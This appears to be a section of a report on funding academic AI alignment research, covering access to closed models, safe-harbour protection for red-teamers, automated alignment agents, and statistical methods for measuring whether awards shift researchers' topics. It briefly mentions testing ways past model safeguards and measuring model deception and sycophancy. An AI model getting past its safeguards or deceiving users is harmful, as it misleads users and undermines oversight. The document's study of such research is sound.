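How much it matters that a developer can withdraw a closed model depends on the claim being made. One transcript is enough to show that a closed model can deceive a user. To claim that it deceives users in 3% of cases, or more often than a rival model, a researcher needs a version that others can test again. Reporting the exact version and date helps only while the developer keeps that version available. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting researchers apply to use some retired models at the normal price.

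These objections are weaker when researchers are studying the product itself. Someone who studies whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice wants to test it with the filters on, because that is the version teenagers use.

### Suspended accounts and the safe harbour proposal

Researchers have to try to break a model's safeguards to test them, and this can look like abuse to the developer. Receiving API credits from Anthropic doesn't exempt researchers from its usage policy, and the company acts against accounts whose prompts break the rules too often. Only researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask for an exemption. Academics without such a contact can apply to a bounty programme for people who find ways past the safeguards. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake.

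In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or a public body such as NAIRR could vet people, so that developers wouldn't be choosing their own critics.

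More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea, but companies have been slow to accept the second commitment, as the terms of both credit programmes show. The law hasn't helped either. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety testing from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it saw the companies' control of accounts as the real obstacle.

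The danger for a funder is that researchers will avoid the most useful tests. A student whose thesis depends on one account has good reason to study how models flatter users instead of testing attacks on safeguards, which could get her account suspended.

### What company ties do to academic work

Researchers who depend on a company may also drift toward questions that suit it. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied academics who also hold a job at a company, which is a much stronger tie than API credits. Yue identified 3,965 such AI researchers, with 77,847 papers, and compared the papers each person wrote with university teams to those the same person wrote with company teams.

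At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of that gap exists because companies hire researchers who are already highly cited. But when Yue compared papers by the same person and adjusted for field, those with company involvement still had 12% to 44% more citations. The advantage was largest for the most cited papers and at companies that published the most research, which fits his view that company resources make some unusually good papers possible.

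Researchers were also more likely to work on engineering and language processing with their company teams, and less likely to work on problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics. Yue can't fully separate the company's influence from researchers' own choices about which ideas to take to which teams. Still, his study is some of the most direct evidence that access combined with a company tie is associated with a change in what academics study.

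Whether such a tie would bring people to alignment depends on what the company wants. Anthropic's programme gives credits only for topics the company considers high priority, which helps a funder who shares its priorities more than a researcher who thinks it is ignoring a problem.

Money complicates evaluation too. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but relies on it for compute and permission to enter.

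### Credits that buy research labour

API credits used to buy only a model to study, but now they also buy something like an assistant's time, because an AI agent can write code, run experiments and draft a report. The credits pay for the tokens the agent uses. At the prices above, a 40-step task with stored input costs about $1.46. At 25 such tasks a day, the agent would cost about $37 a day, and a $1,000 credit would last about 27 days.

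Anthropic tested how far this could go in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). Nine Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. The score was

share of the gap recovered = (strong model's result with weak labels − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one gets 80% when trained on correct labels, a score of 0.5 means that the strong model gets 70% when trained on the weak model's labels. Anthropic's researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of trying known methods. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost around $18,000, or $22 an hour. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

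Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check using an OpenAI model on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's agents could use a score to check immediately whether an idea had worked, while an open-ended question requires somebody to judge which experiments matter and whether the answer is meaningful. Two case studies are too few to establish the limits of what agents can do, and newer models may already be able to do more.

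In CSET's 2022 survey, more researchers would have spent extra money on people than on compute. "People" included both engineers and those who can choose a good question, and agents seem to be replacing the engineers much faster. If agents did half the engineering, the hypothetical laboratory with enough GPU-hours for four projects but enough engineering for two could perhaps run all four. Compute would then be the limit again. The laboratory would also need somebody to supervise twice as many projects, and MATS Research found that alignment is short of experienced supervisors.

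Agents that can do research labour make API credits more valuable to a professor who has good alignment questions but no engineer. These agents are just as useful to a capabilities laboratory, so unrestricted credits for running them, like unrestricted GPU time, can also support capabilities research.

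## Measuring whether topics moved and what it cost

Programmes that give out compute, weights or credits usually report how many researchers they supported, which doesn't show how many changed topic.

### Counting only the people who moved

Suppose a programme makes 100 awards of $50,000, for a total of $5 million. Three years later, 60 of the recipients work on alignment. A simple count puts the cost at about $83,000 per alignment researcher. But if 45 of the 60 would have been working on alignment without the award, the programme moved only 15 people, at about $333,000 each. In general,

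people moved = N × (p1 − p0)

cost per person moved = c ÷ (p1 − p0)

where N is the number of awards, c the cost of each, p1 the share of recipients who work on alignment, and p0 the share who would have done so without support. If an award draws someone away from alignment, it lowers p1, so the formula already subtracts her.

Nobody can observe p0, and small errors in estimating it greatly change the cost per person moved. If p0 were 40% instead of 45%, that cost would be $250,000. At 55%, it would be $1 million.

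The funder also has to decide in advance what to count. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) recommends a checklist from clinical trials. It covers the people in the study, the alternatives they face, the outcome, how to summarise it, and what to do about events such as a career change or a grant from somebody else. For example, a recipient who joins a company's safety team may stop publishing while working on alignment full-time. A funder could reasonably count her as a success or as a loss to academia, but it should decide which before seeing the results.

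### How many people an evaluation needs

The usual way to estimate p0 is to follow a similar group of people who got no support. Two groups will differ somewhat by chance, so each must be large enough for a real effect to stand out. A standard approximation is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a true difference of the stated size. Comparing 60% with 45% requires 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 people per group. Stafford and colleagues suggest aiming for 90% power where possible, which would require about 228 per group.

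With only 100 people in each group, the study would miss a 15-point effect more than four times in ten. If it found exactly 15 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 point to 29, and the cost per person moved could be anything from $174,000 to $3.8 million.

Most programmes are too small to measure their effect reliably on their own. Even if the Alignment Project had chosen its 60 winners at random from its shortlist of 101, comparing them with the other 41 would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a 15-point effect.

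Following more rejected applicants costs little and increases statistical power, but only up to a point. A programme with 100 winners would reach 80% power if it also followed about 530 rejected applicants, but one with fewer than 84 winners could not reach it however many it followed. Recruiting people who would otherwise be unlikely to work on alignment helps more. A rise from 5% to 20% is also 15 points, but detecting it takes only about 73 people per group.

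### Finding a comparison group

A lottery among proposals that reviewers consider about equally good gives the cleanest comparison. It requires more fundable proposals than awards, and the funder must track the losing applicants as carefully as the winners.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants this way in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of nearly 40%. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, describes the result as inconclusive but a useful proof of concept. The study measured papers and citations, not topics.

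Larger lotteries are possible. The British Academy receives over 1,100 applications a round for its small research grants, and around 60% pass the quality check and enter the draw. That is roughly 660 people, enough to detect a 15-point effect if 100 of them win.

The Academy received only about 600 applications a round before it introduced the lottery, and the number rose afterwards. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?* that the increase was proportionally larger among Asian and British Asian applicants. Comparing grantees from before and after the change would therefore mix the lottery's effect with a change in who applied. Comparing winners and losers within a round avoids this.

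Comparing lottery winners with losers can still miss much of a programme's effect if the call itself changes what applicants study. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 Swedish calls on set topics, with 1,234 applications and 152 winners. In the five years after a call, applicants' papers moved towards its topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than those of similar scientists who hadn't applied, but winners' papers moved no further than losers'.

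Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if the proposal is rejected. Alternatively, the scientists who apply may already have been heading towards the topic. The journal version doesn't claim to have settled which explanation is right, according to a university summary of it, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*

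Results from American energy research are more encouraging. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, found that funded scientists moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched controls did. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, a programme that tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller under general calls. However, matching scientists on their past work can't identify those who had already decided to move.

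If a call for proposals changed the research topics of winning and losing applicants equally, comparing the two groups in a lottery would show no effect, even though the programme had worked. A funder can test for this by randomly choosing which departments to invite, then comparing everyone in those departments with everyone in the rest.

Where a funder won't use a lottery, it can compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff. If a panel funds every proposal that scores 80 or more, a researcher with 81 is probably much like one with 79. This comparison needs recorded scores, a firm cutoff and many applicants close to it, and it gives little evidence about applicants far from the cutoff. It fails if staff move favoured applicants above the cutoff.

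The measurement can also fail if the funder follows only some of the applicants. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science funding holds true* describes a comparison of applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it. Applicants rejected the first time had a higher citation impact when they reapplied than those who had succeeded the first time. The likely reason is that rejected researchers reapply mainly when their work has gone well, so those whose work has gone less well drop out of the data.

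If a new cluster can't serve every laboratory at once, the funder can stagger the start by drawing lots for the order of access and using the laboratories still waiting as the comparison group. The wait has to be long enough for topics to change, probably a year or more. Laboratories that know GPUs are coming may begin an alignment project early or postpone one, and either would bias the result. The comparison group also disappears once the last laboratory starts, so this design can't show whether researchers stay on their new topics.

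A funder with too few GPU-hours can instead cut every award by a formula, as XSEDE did with supercomputer time. To measure the effect of compute this way, the formula must ignore merit and topic, and the size of the cut must vary between projects. If recipients make up the shortfall elsewhere, the comparison will understate the effect. Because every project still gets some compute, this method can measure the effect of having more of it but not the effect of getting access for the first time.

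### Deciding whether a paper is about alignment

The easiest way to measure topic is to count abstracts that contain words such as "alignment" or "interpretability". This count includes genetics papers about aligning DNA sequences and translation papers about aligning words, and it misses some alignment papers that use neither term. Researchers can also relabel their work by adding a sentence to the abstract.

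A classifier, usually a model trained on hand-labelled papers, can take context into account, but its mistakes make a difference between groups harder to detect. If it recognises 90% of people who work on alignment but also flags 10% of those who don't, true shares of 60% and 45% would appear as 58% and 46%. The gap would fall from 15 points to 12, and the study would need about 270 people per group instead of 170. Relabelling can cause errors here too, especially if the classifier uses only abstracts.

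Other studies measure the distance between texts, as Myers did for biomedical grants. Mancuso and Broström gave more weight to words that were rare across the papers, then reduced the vocabulary to 200 topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur together. They scored each paper by its similarity to the call and averaged the scores for each scientist. This method can detect a partial move that a yes-or-no label would miss. But an abstract that borrows the call's phrases will score as more similar even if the experiments haven't changed.

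AI writing tools may make the problem worse. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that AI-assisted proposals tend to resemble ideas funders have already supported. A researcher's text could therefore become more like a funder's language even if her plans haven't changed.

Relabelling raises p1 but not p0, because only people with topic-tied support have much reason to do it. Comparing the groups therefore doesn't cancel it out. If six of the 60 alignment researchers in the opening example relabelled old work, the programme moved nine people, at about $556,000 each.

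A better test uses the parts of a paper that are hard to fake. The funder could remove the title, introduction and acknowledgements from a sample of papers, then ask two specialists to judge the research question, data and experiments without knowing who received support. The specialists should also read papers from before the award, which would probably let them notice if a laboratory's new "oversight" paper repeats last year's experiment on the same data.

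### Safety results that mostly track capability

Specialists may also disagree about whether an honest result is a safety result. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score higher on benchmarks presented as safety measures simply because they are more capable. They computed a capability score from a dozen general benchmarks, using the weighted combination on which models differed most. It explained 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then checked how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking from each safety benchmark.

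| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used to test oversight methods | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less social stereotyping | 29% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
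| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

*From Ren and colleagues, for chat models. A negative figure means that more capable models did worse on safety.*

General benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the top three rows look much like ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were like this. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety, and suggest that people do it partly to appeal to grantmakers.

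Compute grants are especially likely to produce misleading benchmark gains. TruthfulQA scores had an 83% correlation with the amount of compute used in training, so a team could use a grant to train a larger model and report better truthfulness without learning anything about how to make models truthful.

The argument is limited because a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular technique works by raising capability. The Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it can still be useful for comparing techniques on one model. Similarly, a researcher might use QuALITY's questions to see whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers from a stronger model. She cares about how much the supervision helps rather than the raw score.

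Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to a norm of holding the model fixed, because similar norms have failed before. A funder has more leverage because it can make the comparison a condition of payment. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and hidden flaws planted in models, which had no well-established benchmarks, so their analysis doesn't cover much of the interpretability and auditing work that academics do.

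Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. One common bias test, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 safety benchmarks, or 38% of those reviewed, based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that Ren and colleagues looked for a broad link with capability but didn't rerun agents under matched conditions. A low correlation with capability therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, and a funder shouldn't use benchmark scores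 alone to decide who has moved to alignment.

### Whether people stay

A researcher who works on alignment for one year is worth less to the funder than one who stays for ten. The formula can count years instead of people:

cost per extra researcher-year = c ÷ (sum of p1 − p0 over the years)

Suppose the 15-point gap lasts two years, falls to 10 points in the third year and 5 in the fourth, and disappears in the fifth. Each $50,000 award then buys 0.45 researcher-years of work, at about $111,000 per researcher-year. If the gap stayed at 15 points for ten years, the cost would be about $33,000 per researcher-year.

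In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of AI Safety Camp, a training programme, Holton assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does the equivalent of ten years of work. That comes to $3,000 per year of work, but the figure depends heavily on the ten years, which Holton chose for a rough comparison.

Established scientists may not stay on a new topic for long. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grantees in physics, engineering and bioscience. Grantees whose topics were chosen by the funder changed direction more than those who proposed their own, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ended. Myers also found that the shift in topics under American biomedical grants faded.

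Papers that appear soon after a grant ends usually report work the grant paid for, so a funder should check whether researchers have stayed with the topic at least twice, three and five years after support ends. It should check the comparison group on the same dates in case the whole field has moved. New grant applications and the thesis topics of new students are better early signs than papers, because researchers choose those when the grant no longer ties them to the topic.

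### Released weights and joint awards

The cost of releasing a model's weights doesn't rise with the number of users. If a release costs F and U researchers use it,

cost per person moved = F ÷ [U × (p1 − p0)]

Suppose a set of open models costs $500,000 and moves one in every 100 users to alignment. The release then costs $500,000 per person moved if it has 100 users, and $50,000 if it has 1,000. With more than 150 users, it costs less per person moved than the grants' $333,000. Only people who gain something from the release should count as users, since many could have used another open model. If the funder also pays for their GPUs, that cost, unlike the cost of the release, rises with the number of users.

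Such a small effect is very hard to confirm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes over 8,000 people in each group, and a public release leaves no group without access for comparison. The developer could give randomly chosen laboratories the models a year early, but this would detect only fairly large effects. An inexpensive release may still be worth making, even though nobody can properly evaluate its effect.

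Joint awards of cash and access may do better than either part alone, as in these invented results:

| Award | Cost | Rise in share on alignment | Cost per person moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $30,000 | 6 points | $500,000 |
| Compute | $20,000 | 4 points | $500,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | 15 points | $333,000 |

Cash and compute together move more people than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a laboratory needs both an engineer and GPUs. Adding $20,000 of compute to a cash award raises the share of people who move by nine percentage points, at about $222,000 per additional person. A funder that tested only the joint award would learn the $333,000 figure, but to learn whether either part was worth its cost, it would also have to give some people only cash and others only compute.

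### A trial of cash against compute

The best way to find out whether compute is better than money at changing what researchers work on would be a trial with four arms: cash for any topic, compute for any topic, cash for alignment only, and compute for alignment only. Each award should cost the funder the same amount, say $50,000, with compute valued at what the funder pays rather than the list price. A fifth group of eligible researchers would receive nothing, and the only work it would add is tracking them.

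| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Compute against cash, any topic | Does access change topics more than money does? |
| Compute against cash, alignment only | Which brings more people to alignment for equal cost? |
| Alignment only against any topic | How much does the condition add? |
| Compute for any topic against no award | Does free compute alone bring people to alignment? |

Recruits should be academics who don't yet work on alignment. Before learning which award they might get, they would fill in a short form describing their best unstarted project. The form wouldn't mention alignment, because writing about alignment could change their plans. The funder would then assign awards by lottery, giving everyone in a laboratory the same type, because colleagues share GPUs and ideas. Every arm should get the same technical help and support for the same length of time. Both alignment-only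 arms would also need the same milestones.

Some people will refuse an award that they can use only for alignment. The analysis must still count them in their assigned groups, or it would compare only those who accepted the award in two arms with everyone in the other two. The cost calculation should use the money the funder actually spent.

The trial's two main outcomes should be whether a researcher's main topic has changed and whether it is now alignment, both measured three and five years after the award. Specialists who don't know which arm she was in should judge both from her papers and preprints. The funder should publish its definitions and planned comparisons before the first draw.

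If we plan with the earlier figures of 60% and 45%, comparing all the cash awards with all the compute awards takes 85 people per arm, or 340 awards and $17 million. Comparing any two arms separately takes 170 people per arm, or 680 awards and $34 million. Testing whether the topic condition works better with compute than with cash takes about 1,360 awards, if that difference is also 15 points. All these calculations assume that participants are independent, so a trial with several people from each laboratory would need more.

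Few funders of academic alignment research could afford that alone. Awards of $10,000 to doctoral students would cut the cost of the 680-award version to $6.8 million, though awards that small might persuade fewer people to change topics. Several funders could also each run a smaller version of the same trial and pool the results, provided they agree beforehand on who is eligible and what counts as alignment.
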